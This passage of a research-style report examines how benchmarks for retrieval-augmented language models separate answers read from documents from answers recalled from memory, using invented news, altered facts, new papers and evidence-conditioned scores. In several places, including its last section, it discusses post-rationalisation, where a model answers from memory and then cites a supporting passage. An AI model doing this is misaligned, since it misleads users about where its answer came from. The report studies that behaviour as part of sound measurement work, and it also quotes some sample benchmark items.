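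Xia's ratio has another limit when answers are scored only as right or wrong. For a single question, it is defined only if the model is wrong with no evidence and right with the gold evidence, and then it can only be 0 or 1. Xia presents it as a measure of how scores change between conditions, and says it doesn't prove that the model used a specific passage.

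## Can a benchmark use documents that no model could already know?

Subtraction works best when the closed-book score is low, so some researchers design benchmarks to bring that score close to zero. Accuracy with the documents then depends almost entirely on reading, as it does when a model answers questions about a firm's private contracts. They have tried inventing documents, changing the facts in existing ones, and collecting documents that appeared after the models' training ended.

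### Invented news

In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 news stories, each a timeline of ten events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 single-sentence facts and updated a record of the people, companies and places involved. The researchers checked the invented names against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. After each event, GPT-4o also proposed several incompatible continuations, and the researchers chose one at random because GPT-4o might otherwise have retold a real scandal with the names changed.

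GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 news articles, each covering some of the facts about one event, and a set of questions. In one story, the blogger Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal, and later questions whether an ethical certification programme is robust enough. One question asks what the author of the #SourcingScandal investigation questioned about the programme. This is a multi-hop question because a reader needs one fact to identify Renek and another to find the answer. Other questions ask how many days passed between two events.

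Glockner and colleagues know which facts each question needs and which articles contain them, so they can control what evidence a model sees. They may give it every article published up to the date of the question, or the same set without the articles that contain one of the necessary facts. Sometimes one article contains both facts, so removing it removes both. The model chooses from seven options, including that the question can't be answered.

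Qwen2.5-32B had the best overall score of the seven open models tested. With complete evidence, it answered 79% of the multi-hop questions correctly, but when a fact was missing, it recognised that it couldn't answer only 42% of the time. The models missed gaps most often when the missing fact was a linking one, such as who wrote the #SourcingScandal investigation. In 70% to 91% of those errors, they gave the answer that would have been right with complete evidence.

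On real documents, such an answer might be justified. One HotpotQA question is about the distance from London to the parish that contains a house called Shenley Hall. A model given only the distance may already know from training where the house is. In NeoQA, such an answer has to be a guess, because no model can know from training who wrote Renek's investigation.

The score without documents was not close to zero. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of questions with no articles and four options each. It got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, about what chance would give, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. The usual correction for guessing gives

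$$\frac{0.536 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.38,$$

so the model would seem to know 38% of the answers about a world that doesn't exist.

The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions or options. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo benefited because a closely related model, GPT-4o, wrote them. A language model may word a true answer slightly differently from the wrong ones it makes up, and a related model may assign the true one a higher probability. The time-span result fits this explanation, since there are few ways to word a number of days. But the model could also produce this pattern by using common sense. Some doubts about a certification programme are more likely than others, while 12 days is no more likely than 15. Testing a model from an unrelated family, or having people write the options, would help distinguish the two explanations.

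Removing the answer options seems to help a great deal. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) had models write short answers to questions from FictionalQA, a set of machine-written documents about 100 fictional events. Without the documents, the models were right only 1% to 3% of the time. They had at most 12 billion parameters, so a larger model might guess better.

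Because models could gain so little from memory, Ross and colleagues could attribute differences in accuracy to the documents. Several copies or paraphrases of one document helped no more than a single copy, but documents in different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17% to 47%.

### Real names with changing facts

The Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark keeps real names and changes what the documents say about them. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16,033 facts about entities taken from Wikipedia. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as a sports event, "host country" and the country's name. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-MAX wrote a document around each fact, with a placeholder for the value. For each test, a program fills the placeholder with one of several candidates of the same type, so the model reads an ordinary sentence.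 The main experiments tested every question with three different values and averaged the scores.

A model that ignores the documents and always gives the answer it remembers can match at most one of three different values, so it scores no more than a third on that question. The paper reports no score without documents, so this limit is the only guide to how much memory could contribute. The limit does not hold for some questions that compare two entities, because different values can lead to the same answer.

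Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the English questions, at 84.9%, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, scored lowest, at 57.6%. When Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, they found that for about 30% of the questions, each model was right with some values and wrong with others. A test with a single value would have recorded those questions as simply right or wrong. Some of this variation may be chance, and some may arise because a model reads a value more reliably when that value resembles the one it memorized. Counting how often the wrong answers were the original facts would help show whether this happens.

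Some of the questions require outside knowledge by design. One asks whether there is a toll on the expressway from Guangzhou to Shenzhen, and the document says only that expressways within a province are free. Answering also requires knowing that both cities are in the same province. Some tests of biology agents hide the names of genes. If this benchmark similarly used invented cities, the question would have no answer unless the document also gave their provinces. Removing names therefore blocks memorised answers, but also knowledge that a good reader would use.

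Keeping the names creates a different problem, because some of the documents become hard to believe. One of them dates a performance of Mozart's *Turkish March* by Bobby McFerrin, a singer born in 1950, to 7 October 1783. The document was included as a distractor for a question about Mozart's own performance, and GPT-4o gave its date as the answer. When the document that supports the correct answer is equally odd, a model that rejects it loses a point, even though rejecting it would be sensible outside the test. A low score can therefore mean that a model reads badly, relies too much on its memory, or detects that something in the document is wrong.

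### New scientific papers

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, built HybridRAG-Bench from papers that appeared on arXiv, an online research archive, after the models' published training cutoffs. A language model extracted facts from the papers and linked them in a graph, in which a path might run from a method to a dataset to a result. A language model then turned selected paths and their supporting text into questions and answers. A judge model removed questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied material, and a filter removed those with phrases such as "in this paper". This left 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics.

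Lin and colleagues assume that every fact and answer is newer than the models' training data, so that memory alone can't produce a correct answer. Yet seven models scored between 20% and 44% when asked directly without documents. Adding passages found by an ordinary text search usually raised scores, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 43.6% to 41.8% on the governance questions.

The scores for each type of question explain much of this. The table gives them for Qwen2.5-72B on the governance set. Without documents, the model reasoned step by step before answering.

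| Type of question | Number | Without documents | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 238 | 27.5% | 51.7% |
| One fact with a condition | 128 | 27.3% | 68.4% |
| Several facts | 149 | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| Several facts, harder | 166 | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Counterfactual | 173 | 91.9% | 23.4% |
| Open-ended | 112 | 40.7% | 72.3% |

A counterfactual question here asks how a conclusion would change if, for example, the researchers had used a different method. The instructions for the reference answers required caution and no unsupported facts. A model that has never seen the paper can also write a cautious, general answer, and a judge will often accept it. A model given documents may instead look for a statement about the imagined case and find none. Lin and colleagues saw this when they supplied a few facts from the graph and models often replied that they didn't know.

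The retrieved passages raise accuracy by about 5 points over the whole set, weighted by the number of questions, and by 21 points without the counterfactual questions. Models can answer counterfactual questions by being careful, so including them hides most of the benefit of the documents.

Even without those questions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 27% of the time with no documents. It probably didn't remember the papers. Qwen3-VL, whose reported training data runs to the second half of 2025, scored about 30% in all three fields when asked directly, while DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model with an earlier reported cutoff of July 2024, scored 38% to 44%. More likely, the new papers contain old facts. A recent paper on reinforcement learning will describe methods that are years old, and a model may already know the answer to a question about one of them. The quality checks removed questions that couldn't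 be answered from the papers, but didn't remove those a model could answer without them.

A strong model may also be able to work out a new result. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, paid doctoral students to write questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. They kept a question only if a model without web access failed it three times with no help and got it right at least once when given the necessary concepts. The 14 models they tested still averaged 55.9% without documents. Some of those models were stronger than the ones used for screening, and a theoretical conclusion can follow from premises that a model already knows.

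Supplying only the relevant papers raised the average to 62.9%. Adding distracting papers on similar topics lowered it to 51.2%, and 12 of the 14 models then did worse than they had with no documents. Ying and colleagues conclude that documents can draw a model away from reasoning that was working. But they also shortened long inputs, by default to the first and last 15,000 characters, so the models may not have received some of the necessary passages.

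### How new material ages

Material that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next. Lin and colleagues show how quickly this happens by asking three generations of Qwen models questions about films and sport without giving them any documents. The questions come from CRAG, a benchmark from March 2024. Fast-changing facts are those that soon go out of date, such as a director's latest film.

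| Questions | Qwen2-72B (data to June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all | 24.4% | 34.3% | 43.9% |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Sport, all | 16.2% | 23.8% | 32.7% |
| Sport, fast-changing facts | 3.8% | 11.6% | 27.4% |

If the reported dates are right, Qwen2.5's training data ended before the questions existed, so its gains over Qwen2 can't come from leaked test items. Qwen2.5 must have stored more of the underlying facts or produced better guesses.

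General improvement could account for part of the rise. Lin and colleagues call that improvement modest because Qwen3's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers, was only 6.7% above Qwen2's. The percentage is misleading because these ratings have no natural zero. Qwen3's 84-point lead means people would prefer its answer about 62% of the time. Still, better general ability can hardly explain a sevenfold rise on fast-changing sports facts in a model less than half the size.

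A model's published cutoff date is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes dated June 2022 to September 2024, without giving it any articles. Its reported cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023. Accuracy stayed above chance on later news, probably because common sense rules out some of the options.

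Replacing the questions regularly keeps them new, and Lin and colleagues designed their system to generate fresh sets from newer papers. But each edition then has different questions, so if a model scores 60% on one edition and its successor scores 65% on the next, the successor may be better or its questions may be easier. The same problem will arise whenever someone replaces LiveBrowseComp's questions, which cover the previous 90 days.

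A model trained on NeoQA's invented articles could answer questions about Selvia Renek from memory, just as it can about George Harrison. Glockner and colleagues describe NeoQA as reliable for future models, but that depends on keeping it out of their training data, so they encrypted the released files. The Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark has some protection against this problem, because memorising one version of a document doesn't help a model when the next test uses a different value.

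### Does skill on unknown documents carry over to familiar ones?

A benchmark of invented documents is useful to a firm only if models handle the firm's documents about as well as invented ones. Machine-written articles may be easier for them. The documents in FictionalQA have a median length of about 500 words, while a company's annual filing can run to hundreds of pages and contain tables, footnotes and corrections. Glockner and colleagues also discarded 42.5% of their draft questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts it had chosen for them. This removed faulty questions but may also have removed sound ones that were hard. They didn't measure how natural the articles seemed to readers.

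Familiarity with the subject is easier to study, because researchers can change the names and keep the text. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) consistently renamed everything in a network of real facts. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote 6,290 linked documents about this invented world. The researchers then put the real names back to make a second collection with otherwise identical sentences.

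Six models answered 1,200 multi-hop questions about each collection. Without documents, they scored about 20 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers when the names were real and almost zero when they were invented. When given the necessary documents mixed with some distracting ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Gu, Bhat and colleagues suggest that memories of the real entities no longer interfered with the text. *MemoReason* found the opposite, so the effect of familiarity on reading probably varies with the task.

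Searching depended much more on familiar names. When models had to answer after a single search, the advantage of real names was 4.0 points larger for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash than in the test without documents. The search program found fewer of the necessary documents in the invented collection, which seems to have caused much of the gap. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than in the test without documents, but it didn't disappear.

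Gu, Bhat and colleagues also asked models to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often with real names than with invented ones. One model trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels. This is a legitimate use of background knowledge, and a person would do the same. A search agent's score on invented documents may therefore understate how well it would do on a familiar subject.

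Invented documents also can't show what a model does when the text contradicts something it remembers, because the model has no memory of their contents. A model could answer every NeoQA question correctly and still say that Harrison was 25 after someone changed his year of birth in the article. This hardly matters for a firm whose documents describe projects that nobody outside has heard of. A news agency that issues corrections to well-known stories would learn more from a test that keeps the real names and changes the facts.

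## What do scores gain by requiring the right evidence as well as the right answer?

A benchmark can also keep familiar documents and ask the model to cite the part that supports its answer. An *evidence-conditioned score* credits a correct answer only if the cited evidence passes a stated test. The main gain is that readers can check the answers it counts. The score is less useful for telling whether the model read an answer or remembered it, because a model can find the right passage for an answer it already knew, or cite the wrong passage for one it did get from the document.

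### Three early scores

The idea is older than today's language models. FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark from 2018, gives a system a claim and asks it to find sentences in Wikipedia and decide whether they support or refute it. According to *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019), the system gets a point only if its label is right and the sentences it returns, at most five, include all the gold ones. If $\hat{y}$ and $y^*$ are the predicted and correct labels, and $\hat{S}$ and $S^*$ are the returned and gold sentences, the rule is

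$$\text{point} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y^*] \cdot \mathbb{1}[S^* \subseteq \hat{S}], \qquad |\hat{S}| \le 5,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The limit stops a system from returning a whole article, but if a claim has one gold sentence, four irrelevant ones cost nothing.

HotpotQA, also from 2018, penalises irrelevant sentences. Its scoring uses precision $P$, the share of what the system returned that is right, and recall $R$, the share of what it should have returned that it did. For the answer ($A$) these count words, and for the supporting evidence ($S$) they count sentences. *Bactrainus* (2025) sets out the official joint formulas:

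$$P_J = P_A P_S, \qquad R_J = R_A R_S, \qquad F_{1,J} = \frac{2 P_J R_J}{P_J + R_J}.$$

A stricter version, joint exact match, gives a point only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right. Suppose a system answers correctly and returns both gold sentences along with two irrelevant ones. It would get full credit under FEVER's rule. Its joint exact match is zero, and its joint F1 is 0.67 because $P_S$ is 0.5.

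*XHotpotQA* (2026) points out that joint F1 isn't the product of the two separate F1 scores. If the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, each F1 is 0.67 and their product is 0.44, but joint F1 is 0.5.

*KILT* (2020) extended FEVER's rule to several other tasks, including question answering, but checked Wikipedia pages instead of sentences. If an answer has $R$ gold pages and $r$ of them are among the system's top $R$ results, the R-precision is $r/R$. The system gets its usual points for the answer only if R-precision is 1. For most datasets $R$ is 1, so the top result has to be the right page. On the question about George Harrison's age, any system that ranked his article first would pass this check, whichever part of the article it had used.

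These scores are now mostly out of use, although *XHotpotQA*, a benchmark that mixes languages, still uses the joint metric. They were designed for systems that searched for text and then answered from it. All three scores compare the evidence with a list the benchmark's makers drew up in advance.

### Two conditions and five answers

Newer benchmarks also use a second kind of test, which asks whether the cited text entails the answer, meaning that the answer follows from the text. Both kinds fit the same formula. If $c_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and $e_i$ is 1 when its evidence passes, the score over $N$ questions is

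$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, e_i.$$

Outcome-only accuracy is the case in which $e_i$ is always 1, so adding a condition can only lower the score.

Suppose five models answer the Harrison question, for which the gold evidence is the passage with the two dates. Suppose also that the annotators overlooked a later paragraph that says he was 25 when the album came out.

| Answer | What the model did | Outcome only | Citation matches gold | Cited text entails answer |
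|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25" | Subtracted the dates and cited them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "25" | Read the later paragraph and cited it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "25" | Subtracted the dates but cited a paragraph about the recording sessions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "25" | Remembered his age, then cited the dates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "26" | Subtracted wrongly and cited the dates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **40%** | **60%** |

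Three of the four correct answers came from the document. The matching condition accepts one of those three and the entailment condition accepts two. Both also accept the fourth answer, which came from memory. A score that requires the right evidence can therefore understate or overstate how often models answer from the document. The fourth model answered from memory and then cited a passage that supports the answer, which is called post-rationalisation and cannot be detected by checking the citation alone.

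The third model's answer fails under both scores, as it should if the aim is an auditable answer, because it is no use to someone who has to verify it. But this failure doesn't show that the model ignored the document.

### CiteVQA's strict score

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires both the right answer and the right evidence. It has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs, which average 40.6 pages. The model receives the pages and must draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer.

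The researchers used a program to split each page into elements, such as a whole paragraph or table. A language model working as an agent then collected the elements relevant to a possible question, and another wrote the question and answer. To find the gold evidence, the researchers masked the collected elements one at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If it could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the masked element "crucial". They dropped any question with no crucial element, and the remaining questions averaged about 1.6 crucial elements each.

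This procedure tests whether a model's answer depends on each element, which is close to the definition of a document-grounded answer. But it tests only the model that helped build the benchmark. For the models being evaluated, the benchmark checks only where they draw their boxes.

A tested model's response gets three marks. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, grades the answer from 0 to 5 against the reference (Ans) and grades how well the boxed evidence supports the answer, also from 0 to 5 (Rel). The third mark, Rec, is the share of crucial elements that the model found. An element counts as found if the area shared by its box and the model's box is at least half of the total area the two cover. *Strict Attributed Accuracy* then gives the response one point if

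$$\text{Ans} \ge 4 \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \ge 0.6).$$

A model can thus pass if its evidence matches the gold evidence or if the judge rates its evidence as good enough. To pass by matching, it must find every crucial element when a question has one or two, and at least two when a question has three. Asked how much the energy gap of the compound NbO₂ widens between two states, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer, 0.26 electronvolts, but found only half of the crucial evidence. It passed because the judge gave its evidence a 4.

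Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows ten of them, with the answer grades rescaled to 100.

| Model | Mean answer grade | Strict score | Crucial pages found | Crucial elements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3% | 27.4% |
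| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 64.4% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.4 | 10.7 | 25.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 48.4 | 6.2 | 22.6% | 3.0% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus are within 1.2 points of one another on their answers but almost 60 points apart on the strict score, which also requires the right evidence. A firm that needs to trace every figure to its source would need the strict score to choose among them. None of the 12 open models scored above 22.5.

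The first column is an average grade, not a share of answers, so the 68-point gap between the columns for Qwen3.6-Plus doesn't mean that 68% of its answers were right but badly cited. Its score of 85.9 corresponds to an average of about 4.3 out of 5. If the judge gives whole-number grades, that average could come from 65% of answers getting a 5 and the rest a 3, or from every answer getting a 4 or a 5. The share of answers that were good enough but failed on their evidence could therefore be between 47% and 83%. For GPT-5.4 it is between 9% and 41%, and for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview it is between 0% and 24%.

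The second way to earn a point, through the judge's opinion of the evidence, matters a good deal. GPT-5.4 found 31.0% of the crucial elements on average, so at most 52% of its responses can have reached the 0.6 threshold. At least 7 of its 59 points must therefore have come from the judge's opinion, and probably many more, since most questions have only one or two crucial elements and a response must find all of them to reach 0.6.

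### What a wrong box shows

Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong citation an "attribution hallucination", and suggest that the model may be guessing from background knowledge. Some of the PDFs may well be in the models' training data, because they come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. But a model could also read the right table and then cite the wrong place.

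The benchmark's filter suggests that memory isn't the main reason strict scores are lower than answer grades. Before finding the crucial evidence, the researchers removed every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without documents, but that model's strict score is still 50 points below its answer grade. Text in the document may still have prompted it to recall some facts. We can infer less about the other models from the filter because they may remember answers that Qwen3-VL-235B doesn't, as Qwen3.6-Plus might.

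One of GPT-5.4's errors looks much more like a misplaced box than an answer from memory. The question asks for the hourly rates of two kinds of staff in each of a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for a technical lead, and named the right table in its text. But it drew its box around a different price table, which lists $145 for the first year. The model is unlikely to have memorised ten rates from an obscure contract, and it couldn't have got them from the table it boxed, so it almost certainly read them from the right table.

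Ma and colleagues checked whether the strict score only measures how neatly models draw boxes. Slightly misplaced boxes accounted for 1% to 5% of failures. Wrong pages and wrong elements accounted for 35% to 52%, and the rest were wrong answers. Small drawing errors therefore explain few of the failures, but larger ones could explain more. The "wrong page" group includes responses with no box, and it would also include responses that gave the page number printed on the page when the instructions asked for a count from the start of the file.

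Image quality also affects scores. Halving the number of pixels per page lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer grade from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict score from 22.5 to 11.8. Much of that drop must come from trouble seeing or locating things, because lowering the resolution doesn't change what a model learned in training. Most of the open models received shrunken pages, while the Gemini models received the original PDFs, which may explain part of the gap between them. It can't explain Qwen3.6-Plus's low score, because that model received full-resolution pages.

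*DocScope* filters more strictly, discarding questions that six leading models could answer without the documents, which makes memory a less likely explanation for a correct answer. Thirteen people then marked the evidence for the remaining 1,124 questions. A model has to report the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts it took from them and its answer. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's correct answers had a complete chain of evidence, and that was the highest share of any model tested. Another 52% had a partly reliable chain, and 19% had a completely unreliable one.

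These figures may be less bad than they look, because questions in *DocScope* have about four evidence regions on average. If a complete chain requires every region, a model with an independent 73% chance of finding each one will find all four only 28% of the time, though it will still find most of the evidence for most questions.

*DocScope* also tested models that were given some of the evidence directly. Giving four models the right pages raised accuracy, by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Marking the right regions on those pages added little more, although reporting regions was the weakest stage for every model. This suggests that a model can often find and use the right table even when it can't draw a box around it. Giving the models the relevant facts in words helped most, so they seem to have missed more answers by misreading tables and charts than by looking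 in the wrong place.

*CiteVQA* and *DocScope* rank Gemini and GPT-5.4 in opposite orders for how accurately they locate evidence. In *CiteVQA*, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview found 66% of the crucial elements and GPT-5.4 found 31%. In *DocScope*, which scores regions only on pages the model had correctly identified, GPT-5.4 scored 57.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.7. The benchmarks use different documents and measures, and *DocScope* uses a judge model to decide whether a region is covered instead of calculating the overlap. Such a large reversal would be surprising if wrong boxes mainly showed that a model was answering from memory.

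*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates pointing to the evidence from answering the question. It gave models a single page and a question and set them three tasks. In the first, the model answered and drew a box around the evidence. In the second, it only drew the box. In the third, it was given the correct answer and had to box the evidence for it. A model that fails the third task has trouble pointing to the evidence, since it no longer has to know or find the answer.

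The table gives average F1 scores for the boxes across the benchmark's seven test sets.

| Model | Answer and box | Box only | Box, given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9 | 15.3 | 18.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, trained to draw boxes | 63.9 | 61.7 | 68.1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the models without special training, scored below 50 even when given both the page and the answer. Most of its errors in the first column would probably have occurred whether its answers came from the document or from memory.

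The last two rows show how far training can change a joint score without improving the answers. De Grandis and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B for 24 hours on their three tasks. Its average answer accuracy fell from 59% to 56%, but the share of questions where it got both the answer and the box right rose more than fivefold. The training may also have changed how the model reads, but the simplest explanation is that the model learned to report locations, and that its joint score had been low mostly because it lacked that skill.

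Models also use different coordinate systems. Some give positions in pixels and others on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so De Grandis and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each model and separate programs to interpret its boxes. *CiteVQA* gave every model the same instructions, so a model that normally uses a different system could have lost points for that reason alone.

### Valid evidence that the annotators missed

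A matching score can also be too low when a document supports an answer in more than one place. Annual reports, for instance, often give the same revenue figure in the summary, a table and the notes. If the gold evidence includes only the table, a model that read and cited the summary gets no credit.

*CiteVQA*'s masking procedure handles only some of this repetition. If the agent collected both the table and the summary, masking either one would leave the answer in the other, so neither would count as crucial and the question might be dropped. If the agent collected only the table, the table would count as crucial and the summary would be missed. The judge's relevance grade is meant to give credit to a model that cites the summary.

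Experts reviewed 200 *CiteVQA* items and gave the evidence the pipeline had chosen an average score of 4.91 out of 5. A high score means that this evidence supports the answer, but it doesn't rule out equally good evidence elsewhere in the document.

De Grandis and colleagues tried to remove questions with repeated evidence. They masked each element of a page in turn and measured how much harder the reference answer became for a model to predict, using perplexity. The score for a region $Q$ of a page $I$ is

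$$\Delta_Q = \log \rho_{I \setminus Q} - \log \rho_I,$$

where $\rho_I$ is the perplexity of the answer given the full page and $\rho_{I \setminus Q}$ is its perplexity with the region masked. The element with the highest score became the gold evidence. They discarded an example if that score was below 0.1. For sources that came without marked evidence, they also discarded it if the runner-up was too close, since the answer might then appear in both places.

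To check the result, three people marked every valid region on samples from each source. After filtering, the automatically chosen region agreed with one of theirs more than 95% of the time on some sources, but less often on others. Masking the chosen region also made the reference answer less likely in 88.9% of cases for a second model, InternVL2.5-8B, which had not helped choose the region. In the other 11%, the second model may have found the answer elsewhere on the page, remembered it or guessed it. A benchmark that requires a match with the chosen region would penalise a citation to a valid alternative in any of those cases.

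The problem remains even with careful human annotation, because people disagree about where evidence begins and ends. Ma and colleagues report that in ViDoRe V3, an earlier benchmark, boxes drawn by different annotators had an average overlap of 0.50. *CiteVQA* uses the same figure as its threshold for a match, so many of those annotators' boxes would have failed to match one another under its rule. Using whole paragraphs and tables as units helps, and scoring by page, as MADQA's citation score does, avoids the question of boundaries. But a page-level score is easier to get, because a page can contain the right table and several wrong ones.

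### Judges that already know the answer

The entailment condition avoids a fixed list of gold evidence but needs a judge, usually another language model. If that model has memorized that Harrison was 25, it may label a paragraph about recording sessions as support for "25" because the claim is true.

Lee and colleagues' experiments with false reference answers show when a judge's own knowledge is most likely to interfere with its grading, though they didn't test judges on citations. They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. When they replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge believed, its accuracy hardly changed. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, and they failed mainly when the reference contradicted what they believed. They also failed more often when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.

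Using a larger judge didn't reliably help. Qwen-2.5-32B was more easily swayed than the 7-billion-parameter version. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem either. Models trained to reason at length did better. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B marked 49.3% of answers correctly, while the reasoning version marked 85.2% correctly.

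In an ordinary benchmark the reference answers are true, so the same tendency would probably make a judge too lenient about citations. It might accept a correct answer even when the cited text leaves out a necessary fact. This leniency would help answers from memory most, because the judge is likely to have learned the same facts. One could measure it by pairing true answers with irrelevant passages and counting how many pairs the judge accepts.

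*CiteVQA*'s check on its judges can't settle this because it compares average grades, while each response passes or fails according to whether its own grade reaches 4. On 200 responses, the average grades from two judge models were within 0.16 points of the average from human experts. But if a judge gave a 5 to ten responses that deserved a 3, and a 3 to ten that deserved a 5, its average would be correct even though it had passed or failed all 20 wrongly.

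### Support from a model's own notes

A judge's prior knowledge matters less when the facts are invented. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of what they learn about a user over many conversations. It has 61,210 questions about conversations between made-up users and an assistant. A model writes and revises notes as it goes through the conversations, then retrieves up to 16 of them to answer each question.

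Each model writes different notes, so there is no fixed set of gold passages to cite. Tao and colleagues therefore use the second condition. Their *grounded accuracy* is the share of all questions for which the answer is correct and the retrieved notes support it. They also report how many correct answers lacked that support.

| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Correct answers without support | Declined to answer |
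|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 74.9% | 69.3% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 46.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.9% | 51.2% | 6.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42.4% | 40.7% | 4.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 34.2% | 10.3% | 43.1% |

Requiring the right evidence as well as the right answer changes the ranking of several models. Qwen3-4B beats Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary accuracy but falls behind it when answers also need support. Tao and colleagues attribute this reversal to how willing the models are to answer. Qwen3-4B seldom declines and is sometimes right without support, while Qwen3.5-9B declines far more often. GPT-OSS-120B similarly falls behind Qwen3.5-397B when support is required.

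The unsupported answers can't be memories of the users, because the users don't exist. Some must be guesses, helped by the wording of the question or by common sense about what people usually want. Others may have support in the notes that the scoring missed. So even where parametric memory can supply almost nothing, more than a quarter of a model's correct answers can fail the evidence test. On a benchmark of real documents, readers could easily mistake the same failures for recall.

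Grounded accuracy also doesn't check whether the model's notes are faithful to the conversation. If a model misunderstands a conversation, writes down a guess and later answers from that note, its answer counts as supported when the guess happens to be right. This could happen with the open models, since on average only 54% of their notes matched a note that the annotators thought worth keeping, though many of the others may be accurate but unimportant.

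Tao and colleagues had human reviewers check 5,935 of the judge's decisions about whether answers were correct, and the reviewers agreed with 86.5% of them. The difference between the two accuracy columns depends on the judge's decisions about support, which the reviewers didn't check.

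## Does a correct citation show that the document was used?

A model can answer from memory and cite a passage that agrees with the answer, which is called post-rationalisation. Such an answer can score well even on a demanding evidence-conditioned metric like Strict Attributed Accuracy. Checking the citation won't reveal that the answer came from memory, so researchers have looked for ways to test whether the cited passage influenced the answer.

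### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the first document may have taken the answer from it, or may have answered from memory and then found a document that agreed, which is called post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. If the model instead cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", checking whether the document supports the answer will expose the error, but this check can't detect post-rationalisation when the cited document does support the answer.

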